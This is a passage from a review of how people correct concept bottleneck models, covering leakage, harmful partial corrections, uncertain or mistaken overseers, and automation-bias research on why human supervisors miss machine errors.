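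Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that such training makes leakage harmless in many cases. He adds one term to the usual training objective, the error in the answer after replacing every concept with its true value. He tested this on bird photographs, using only 22 concepts and a model that gives $f$ another 500 unlabelled values computed from the photograph. Correction barely helped this model without the extra term, but with it, accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts. Before any corrections, the model trained with the term was already 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model limited to the 22 concepts.

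The larger model could have relied on its 500 other values instead of the concepts. To check, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that counted most towards each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those of the independently trained model. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point matched on 4.5. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that the larger model had learned to use the concepts in much the same way as the independently trained one.

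However, the extra term only covers the case in which the overseer corrects everything. A model can handle that well and still get worse on the way there, and the arithmetic is easy to see in the formula for the knee grade from earlier,

$$f = 0.3 + 1.2 \times \text{spur} + 0.8 \times \text{narrowing}.$$

Suppose the knee has no spur but does have a narrowed joint space, so the true values are 0 for the spur and 1 for the narrowing, and the grade should be 1.1. The model estimates 0.6 and 0.1, but the two errors cancel and its grade is also 1.1. If the radiologist corrects only the spur value, the grade drops to 0.38. If she also corrects the narrowing value, it returns to 1.1.

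Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting only some of a model's concepts raises its average loss (the numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers). They trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, as intended, where it had previously raised it. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

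Their remedy penalises each harmful step. Let $\ell(S)$ be the loss after correcting the concepts in a set $S$. During training, the computer picks a random set and one further concept $i$, and adds the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \ell(S \cup \{i\}) - \ell(S)\bigr),$$

which is zero unless the additional correction makes things worse. Training with both terms reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. It also cut the average size of the worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without correction stayed at about 78% throughout.

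Those percentages make the harm sound worse than it was. An order counts as harmful if the loss rises even slightly at one point, and the rises were small on average. The orders were also random, whereas a sensible overseer would start with the doubtful concepts. Still, people normally stop after a few corrections, so developers should test a model after two or three corrections as well as after all of them. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the answer depended on.

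Verghese and colleagues also prove a more general result about two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage. The first is that the extra values should carry all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. The second is that the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own position. Verghese and colleagues construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, yet a right correction raises the expected error by any chosen amount. This can happen because $f$ may have learned to combine a mistaken concept value with the extra values, and a correction changes only the concept value. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the conditions guarantee nothing by themselves, because the effect of a correction also depends on $f$. The proof shows how much a correction can increase the error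 even when the conditions are nearly met, which is why testing the model's responses directly is safer than inspecting what its values contain.

### Making each correction go further

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one value does not change the others, even if the same mistake affected several. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. The network learns from the training labels which concepts go together, so confirming that a bird has a white wing raises the predicted probability that it has a white belly. It never changes a value the overseer has entered. The updated values also determine which concept to ask about next.

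With this addition, the bird model needed about 16 simulated corrections to reach 93.9% accuracy, compared with about 24 without it. On a set of animal photographs, 12 corrections were enough for 98% accuracy, compared with 19. The method can't supply missing information, though. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the model had only eight concepts, accuracy stayed below 38% even with all eight corrected. The network also treats whatever the overseer enters as true, so a wrong entry would presumably cause errors in related concepts too.

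A correction can also help with later cases. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) gave a model a memory of its past mistakes and the corrections that fixed them. When the model's internal representation of a new image is close to that of a stored mistake, the model automatically applies the stored correction. They compared this with fine-tuning, or training the model further on the same corrected cases. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

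| Test | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning did better in two of the three tests. The bird test was also fairly easy for the memory, because the new photographs were altered copies of the ones Steinmann and colleagues had corrected. When they moved a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the memory raised accuracy from 51.0% to only 57.3% (guessing would give about 50%). The memory's advantage is that people can inspect it and delete a bad entry, which is much harder after fine-tuning. This matters because the method treats every stored correction as right and would apply a wrong one to every similar case.

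The memory can also flag new cases that resemble old mistakes so that a person can review them. This could catch some of the confident errors that an overseer misses when she reviews only uncertain cases. On the digits with misleading colours, the memory ranked a randomly chosen mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own confidence. On ordinary bird photographs, the two methods performed almost equally.

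### Correcting a network that has no concepts

Most neural networks have no concept list to edit. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to correct them anyway, using a small set of examples with concept labels. They first train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the concepts from the numbers in one of the network's middle layers. When a doctor enters a finding, the computer searches for new middle-layer numbers $z'$ that agree with her according to the probe but stay close to the original numbers $z$. It does this by minimising

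$$\lambda L\bigl(q(z'), c'\bigr) + d(z, z'),$$

where $q$ is the probe, $c'$ is the list of values she wants, $L$ measures the disagreement between them, and $d$ is the distance from the original numbers. Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly agreement with her counts. The rest of the network then runs on $z'$.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so editing that information might not change the answer. Laguna and colleagues therefore measure how much correcting the concepts reduces the loss on average, then fine-tune the network with corrections included to increase that reduction. Fine-tuning made simulated corrections considerably more effective. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to correction than concept bottleneck models did. However, all the bottleneck models in that comparison were jointly trained, and Koh and colleagues had found that independently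 trained models respond better to correction.

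## Corrections from people who are unsure or mistaken

Oracle corrections always insert the true value, but people looking at a photograph may be unsure what they see, or confident and wrong. The harm depends on how often they err, which judgements they get wrong and how the model was trained. Most of the evidence comes from simulated overseers, because researchers can set their error rate.

### Putting a number on doubt

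Many concept bottleneck models represent a concept as a probability, so an unsure overseer can enter 0.7 instead of 1. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of such uncertain corrections, starting with simulated doubt. In one task, the model has to count the ones among ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and its ten concepts record which digits are ones. A setting $\delta$ controls the amount of doubt. For a 1, the concept value is a random number between $1-\delta$ and 1, and for a 0, it is between 0 and $\delta$. The image is then blended to match, so a value of 0.7 goes with a picture that is 70% a one and 30% a zero.

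Models trained on plain 0s and 1s gained much less from these corrections, even when the doubt was slight. For concept embedding models the drop was especially sharp at $\delta = 0.6$, where the value for a 0 can be higher than the value for a 1. Collins and colleagues saw similar losses on chest x-rays. Training on softened labels helped, even when the doubt in training differed from the overseer's, but too much softening made the models worse.

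Real doubt is harder to express as probabilities. The people who originally labelled the bird photographs marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and nobody knows what probability they meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values, and the choice sometimes greatly changed the corrected model's accuracy.

It is also unclear which options the doubt covers. Someone who says that a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it isn't rounded. If the computer takes "probably" to mean 0.7 and spreads the doubt over every option, it enters 0.7 for "dagger" and 0.3 for each of the others. With nine shapes, the probabilities add up to 3.1, when they should add up to 1 because a beak has only one shape. Spreading the doubt this widely made corrections substantially less useful, probably because it treated people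 as less sure than they were.

The chest x-ray labels had a simpler version of the same problem. About 5% were marked "uncertain", and entering these as 0 made them identical to "absent". Corrections worked better when uncertain labels had any value above 0.

Collins and colleagues built an interface to find out what people believe, in which a person picks the plausible options for a feature and drags a bar to show how likely each one is. They paid 89 people online to each describe all 28 groups of features for two bird photographs. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 annotations. About half the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, so the set is harder than average.

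Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, partly because it was easy to give rare options such as purple a zero. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. Many also left the bar at its default position of 50. The researchers judged accuracy against average labels for each species, so some apparent errors were accurate descriptions of an unusual bird. But they also found real mistakes when they checked by hand.

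Models did poorly when given these annotations as corrections, and training on uncertain labels recovered only part of the loss. In one test, the computer was given the species and the person's answers in advance, and always used the most helpful remaining answer next. Accuracy rose quickly, then fell once only harmful answers were left. Answers about the colour of a bird's upper parts were often among the last used. No real system could choose answers this way, because it would need to know the species already. Still, the test shows that some of a person's answers about a bird can help the model while others mislead it.

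Collins and colleagues nevertheless argue that people should be allowed to express doubt. If a bird's tail is hidden, forcing someone to choose its shape may do more harm than accepting a poorly estimated probability.

### Models that learned from wrong labels

Mistakes people make when labelling the training data also affect how well a model responds to corrections later. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a share of the concept labels in the bird training set and changed the same share of the species labels. (Flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as changing both.) They then set every concept on the test photographs to its true value.

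| Share of training labels changed | Birds identified before correction | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With up to 20% of labels flipped, correcting every concept repaired nearly all the damage, which suggests that the wrong labels had mainly harmed $g$, the part that reads concepts from the photograph. At 40%, they had also badly harmed $f$, which correcting concepts does not change. Park and colleagues trained the two parts independently, so $f$ had learned the link between features and species from the flipped labels. When they examined its weights for one species of sparrow at 40%, the most informative features had lost most of their influence and irrelevant features had gained influence. Even with every concept corrected, this model did worse than the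 cleanly trained model without any corrections. A rate of 40% is extreme, though, since yes-or-no labels flipped half the time would contain no information.

They also inserted wrong values on purpose. A few wrong corrections slightly reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels, but they reduced it much more in a model trained on noisy labels, presumably because that model no longer scored the right species well above the others. Wrong training labels therefore mean that an overseer's right corrections repair fewer answers and her wrong ones damage more.

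The wrong labels mainly reduced accuracy on a minority of concepts. With 20% of labels flipped, the model got about 66% of these vulnerable concepts right and 99% of the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all vulnerable, so it matters which concepts are corrected. Correcting five concepts at random raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five that the model was least certain about raised it to 71.2%. Correcting the ten least certain raised it to 82.0%, above the uncorrected accuracy of the model trained on clean labels. With 40% of labels flipped, however, even ten well-chosen corrections only raised accuracy from 4.0% to 10.7%.

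### A simulated expert who is right 80% of the time

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the person, the labels or the model. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task with a known rule. The model classifies small pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". A robot scores 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots above 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps, and the rest are nearly always Drents. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body, antennae and no other scoring features has 18 points, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also had knees, it would have 15 points and almost certainly be a Drent.

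The model's knee detector does no better than chance at the resolution it receives, so an overseer who can see the knees can help a lot.

The study compared several lists of concepts. The *exact list* has seven of the eight features in the rule, leaving out elbows. The *annotators' list* imitates what people would write down after seeing a limited sample. It replaces "pointy feet" with the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures, although the test pictures contain ten. The *machine-labelled list* has the same concepts as the annotators' list, but its labels come from CLIP, a program that measures how well a phrase matches an image.

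Corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that saw a sharper version of the picture. The computer selected only robots for which a correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the answer, and started with the concepts most likely to change it. The table shows the accuracy of the basic concept bottleneck model over all robots. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%.

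| Concepts | Source of corrections | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list | True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Exact list | Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Exact list | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Annotators' list | True values | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list | Simulated expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
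| Annotators' list | Language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled list | True values | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Machine-labelled list | Simulated expert | 71.9% | 57.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |

On the exact list, the expert helped most when she could change only one concept. This is because she replaces every value she is asked about, so any concept she reviews ends up 80% accurate. That is a large improvement for knees, which start at about 50%, but would be a loss for a concept the model already gets right 95% of the time. If she reviews all seven concepts, she makes 1.4 mistakes per robot on average. She also had little to gain after the first correction, since even true values added only 0.2 points more.

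A real expert would probably do less harm than this, because she could leave a value alone when she wasn't sure.

The annotators' list had a different problem, because it omitted the foot shape of four in ten test robots. Every foot entry for these robots was correctly marked "absent", and nothing recorded whether their feet were pointy. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Shin and colleagues found the same limit when they hid concepts.

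Three other designs, which can pass extra information from the picture to the answer, also failed to beat the ordinary network on this list. One of them, the concept embedding model, contained the missing information. A simple classifier trained on its internal values for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat 99% of the time. But $f$ had been trained only on familiar feet and made little use of this information.

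### Accuracy where the model errs

The language model and the simulated expert each got about 80% of concepts right, but the expert's corrections helped far more. Across the exact list and the annotators' list, the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that true values would have brought, compared with 11% for the language model's. On the exact list, the language model's corrections made the answers slightly worse.

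The difference was almost entirely due to knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model was right about knees only half the time, which was no better than the detector it was correcting and worse than the expert. To average 80% over seven concepts, it must have been right about 85% of the time on the other six, more often than the expert.

Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two sets of answers about knees. On the exact list, with one correction allowed, the language model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Swapping the answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

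An overseer's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much she will help. Suppose that the model gets a yes-or-no judgement right 95% of the time and that the overseer, answering alone, gets it right 80% of the time. Her average is

$$0.80 = 0.95\,h_{\text{right}} + 0.05\,h_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $h_{\text{right}}$ is her accuracy on cases the model gets right and $h_{\text{wrong}}$ her accuracy on cases it gets wrong. She could be right about all the model's mistakes, with 79% accuracy on the rest, or wrong about all of them, with 84% on the rest. An ordinary test of her skill would give the same score in both cases, but she could repair every error in the first and none in the second. To find out which is true, developers have to test her on cases that the model gets wrong. This is especially important when the overseer is another AI system, since it may find the same things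 difficult.

Developers can also unknowingly limit how much an overseer can help. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a developer who sees knees on both kinds of robot and decides that having knees should never count against being a Glorp. Training under this constraint sets the weight on knees to zero. The model's uncorrected answers improve because they no longer depend on a random guess. But correcting every concept then adds only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint, so after correction the constrained model is less accurate than the unconstrained one.

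A model can also learn when to ask for help. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025), the model can either predict a concept or hand it to a person. During training, a wrong prediction costs 1. Asking costs $\lambda$, plus another 1 if the person's answer is wrong. The best policy under these costs is to ask whenever

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda.$$

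If $\lambda = 0.05$ and the person is right 80% of the time, the model should ask only when its own chance of error is above 25%. A model following this rule would have asked the simulated expert about knees but not about most of the other concepts.

Pugnana and colleagues replace this objective with a smoother one that is easier to train on, and prove that minimising it leads to the same best policy under certain conditions. The method needs a record of the person's answers on training examples, which may be expensive to collect. The model can also query the person too often. When the penalty for querying was close to zero and the simulated person never erred, the model left every final answer to that person.

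### When right values make the answers worse

On the machine-labelled list, even corrections to the true values reduced accuracy, from 71.9% to 53.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy also fell after correction on two other automated lists, one written by a language model and one made up of single words chosen by CLIP. Skirzyński and colleagues suspected that the corrections were erasing leaked information about the answer.

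One test "corrected" the model with its own answers. If the model had scored a concept as present, the computer replaced that score with a standard value for "present", and likewise for "absent". This changes no judgement, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing a finely graded score with a standard one. On one automated list, accuracy on the robots selected for correction fell by 11.3 points with the model's own answers and by 14.7 points with the true ones. On the other two automated lists, the two drops were equal. Most of the harm therefore came from overwriting the scores, regardless of what the overseer entered. On the exact list, entering the model's own answers changed nothing, while entering the true values raised accuracy on the selected robots by 25.4 points.

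They found the same pattern on real photographs. For skin lesions with concepts labelled by clinicians, correction raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With automated labels, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and recovered only to 68.8% after all of them. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the human-labelled model from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the automated one from 84.8% to 44.5%. Choosing between the two bird models by their accuracy before correction would therefore favour the one that correction makes worse. The bird figures come from a single run, but the gap is large.

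A model can answer well even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the bird concepts, and its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of birds, compared with 74.3% for the model trained on human labels. An overseer who entered what she saw would often use a concept differently from how $f$ had learned to use it.

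### How much work the checks save

Even perfect corrections may not be worth the overseer's time. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this on their Sudoku task, with its 27 checks per board. The model decides a board by itself only when it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it decides. Otherwise a person, who never errs in this experiment, checks rows, columns or blocks one at a time, starting with those most likely to settle the question. The measure is

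$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of the 27 checks done}.$$

If the model is unsure about 20 of 100 boards and the person does three checks on each of those 20, she does 60 checks, about the work of checking two whole boards.

On clear images, the basic concept bottleneck model decided 79.8% of boards without help, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary neural network. Allowing up to three checks per undecided board raised the work saved to 81.9%. When the person could check everything, the model decided 88.5% of boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5%. These averages varied a lot between runs, so the differences on clear images are uncertain. Checks helped more on blurry images, where the model made more mistakes. There, the work saved rose from 58.8% to 66.6% with up to three checks per board and peaked at about eight checks per board.

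Checking everything saved little because $f$ had learned the rule imperfectly from examples. It gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% chance of being valid. On clear images, about 42% of the undecided boards stayed undecided even with all 27 constraints verified, although a person who finds one broken row knows the board is invalid.

When developers know the rule, they can write $f$ by hand. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with up to 30% of the boards' training labels flipped. The handwritten rule lost no accuracy, while a learned $f$ lost about five points and the ordinary network about twenty. A handwritten rule would also let the person stop as soon as she found one broken row. Handwritten rules should also suit tasks such as checking that a form has every mandatory section. However, they leave less room for human error. If the person wrongly reports a broken row on a valid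 board, the rule will reject the board.

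## Why overseers let errors through

In most of these simulations, a program chose the values for the overseer to check, and she always checked them. A real overseer has to notice an error before she can correct it, so her repair rate depends on her attention as well as her judgement. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people who supervise machines miss many errors, including some that the evidence on the screen plainly contradicts.

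### The difficulty of supervising a machine

Engineers, following Thomas Sheridan, call this kind of work *supervisory control*. A person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed, as airline pilots do for much of their work. Olson's review of research on cockpit automation, written with US Air Force transport aircraft in mind, describes how pilots instruct the automatic systems, monitor them and intervene, and how they can make new kinds of errors in each task.

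The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than the operator, but they then ask the operator to check that the machine works properly and to take over when it doesn't. People are bad at both. Even a motivated person's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An operator's skills fade when she stops using them, and she has to take over in unusual situations, when she needs them most. If the machine weighs more factors than she can, or decides faster, she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall.

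Readable intermediate judgements partly solve that last problem, because checking for a bone spur is easier than checking a whole diagnosis, but they don't make monitoring less dull.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. It leads to *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and *errors of commission*, in which a person follows a wrong prompt. A radiologist makes the first kind when she overlooks a fracture that the model didn't list, and the second when she accepts the model's report of a bone spur that is really an artefact. *Complacency*, a closely related term, means checking an automated process less than it needs because it usually works.

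The best-known measurement of both errors comes from an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported it as a warning to cockpit designers, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping two symbols aligned with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid sometimes made mistakes. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

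Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But following the aid every time would have produced 88 correct responses. On these figures, the students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 mistakes but responded wrongly to about 5 of its 88 correct prompts, so their supervision improved the result by less than one event in 100.

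On average, the students guessed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

Professionals make the same errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in 1998 that pilots were also likely to remember cues they had expected but that had not been there, so an overseer's account of what she checked may be unreliable. In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists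 read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025*.

### Inattention and deference

One explanation is that people stop looking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. Busy people take attention away from whatever seems to need it least, such as a reliable machine. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they learn that they can check even less. The review finds complacency where other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Getting people to look at the evidence may not be enough either, since they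 can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

Another explanation is that people trust the machine more than it deserves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the two explanations to distinguish two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The paper compares the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deferring to an authority.

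One of their examples looks close to the strong form. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

On this account, neither form applies when there was no contrary evidence to find, or when an unreasonable workload left no time to look for it. If a radiologist accepts a wrong value and nothing in the x-ray gives her reason to doubt it, she has let an error through, but she hasn't shown automation bias, because she lacked the information to correct it.

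Putting the evidence next to the model's judgement may help overseers who weren't looking at it, but it won't help those who have seen it and defer to the model. Jovchevski and colleagues recount findings from Skitka's group that suggest when each failure is more likely. When all the relevant data were easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted the data. When people had to seek the data out, this belief mattered less and vigilance mattered more.

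An overseer may also recognise an error, trust her own view and still leave it uncorrected. EDPS points out that she may fear the consequences if she overrules the system and it later proves right.

### Teachers reviewing a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The error in the mark was very easy to find, because a list stated which of the answer's five parts were right and which were wrong. Four parts were right in the harsh version, making the fair mark 8, and only one was right in the lenient version, making it 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the 5 and the others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave the mark she thought the work deserved.

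A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points from the fair mark. In the harsh version, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.6 points when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

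The label's effect was smaller than the gap that remained under either label. Even with a colleague's harsh mark, teachers' final marks were on average nearly half as far from the fair mark as the proposed mark was, and with a lenient mark they were nearly two-thirds as far. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this gap came from seeing the 5, because no group marked the work without a proposed mark. Some teachers may just be strict or generous.

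Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky because the researchers asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after they had given their marks, and in both versions the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger than 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The researchers urge caution about these comparisons, but the results don't support the idea that people comfortable with AI will supervise it better.

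The five entries in the list are intermediate judgements, and the mark is the final answer. All five entries were right and could be added up in a few seconds, yet the average teacher stopped well short of the total. So people may fail to correct a final answer even when they can see accurate judgements that contradict it. A concept bottleneck model avoids this failure because $f$ adds up the judgements.

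### Whether seeing a model's workings helps

Designers often hope that people will catch more mistakes if they can see how a model reaches its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. The versions of the model behaved identically but used different numbers of features, and only some participants could see each feature's weight.

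People who saw the weights of a model that predicted apartment prices from a few features were better at working out what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. This is probably because the extra detail overwhelmed them, so they overlooked what was unusual about an apartment.

Other research on explanations is mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis in which they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

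The apartment experiments used model weights, which describe how the model treats every apartment and which no participant could correct. An intermediate judgement such as "bone spur: present", by contrast, is about one knee, and a radiologist can compare it with the x-ray. Overload could still be a problem with intermediate judgements, because a screen with 112 bird features also gives an overseer a lot to read besides the photograph.

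### From recommendations to intermediate judgements

Most of these experiments concern final answers or instructions to act, and there is some reason to expect people to do better with intermediate judgements. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked systems partly by which stage of a task the machine performs: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. As machines did more, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they performed worse and knew less about what was going on when it failed. These losses were most likely once machines went beyond analysing information to choosing an action.

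"Bone spur: present" is analysis, while "operate on this knee" is a choice of action. If the pattern holds for AI systems, overseers should miss fewer errors when they review the analysis than when they review the choice of action. But the pattern is an average over fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on such tasks can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones.

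The effort of checking, which Bansal and colleagues quantify, is also lower for intermediate judgements. Comparing "white wing" with a photograph takes about a second, while identifying the species might take an hour with a field guide. The radiologist correcting a list of features also has an advantage over a pilot who has to steer while checking, because reviewing the list is her main task. But this advantage may be smaller than one would hope, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias even where people had only one task, such as looking for cancer on scans.

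But people have already failed to catch errors in intermediate judgements. In Skitka's experiments, some of the wrong instructions implied that a gauge was in its red zone when it wasn't, which participants could have checked at a glance. The Patriot system's threat classification was also an intermediate judgement, since the crew still had to decide whether to fire.

Dividing an answer into many judgements also makes errors rarer among the items a person checks. The bird models, for example, got a far smaller share of concepts wrong than of species, so a reviewer sees a long run of correct concepts between mistakes. Bainbridge thought people were worst at this kind of monitoring. A list of concepts can also encourage errors of omission. If it has no entry for a fracture, nothing prompts the radiologist to look for one, and a tidy list of other findings may suggest that the model has covered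 everything.

How well overseers catch errors therefore probably depends on the kind of judgement they are checking. An overseer checking a short list of features visible in the image has a fair chance of doing better than people do with final recommendations. This is less likely with a long chain of reasoning, because checking one step may mean redoing the work behind it, and the overseer has to keep checking through many steps that are mostly right.

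### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. The EU AI Act takes this approach by requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged pictures with the mix that the AI got wrong. (For the second experiment, the figures average two versions of the task.)

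| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

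The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, people who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so it is unclear whether the wording matters.

The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, but this time it barely helped while the AI was on. Warned participants made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in the last phase, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

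The last column also shows that people kept making some of the AI's mistakes after it was gone. An overseer who repeatedly sees the same wrong value may come to share the error and then be unable to catch it.

### Training, prompts and a second person

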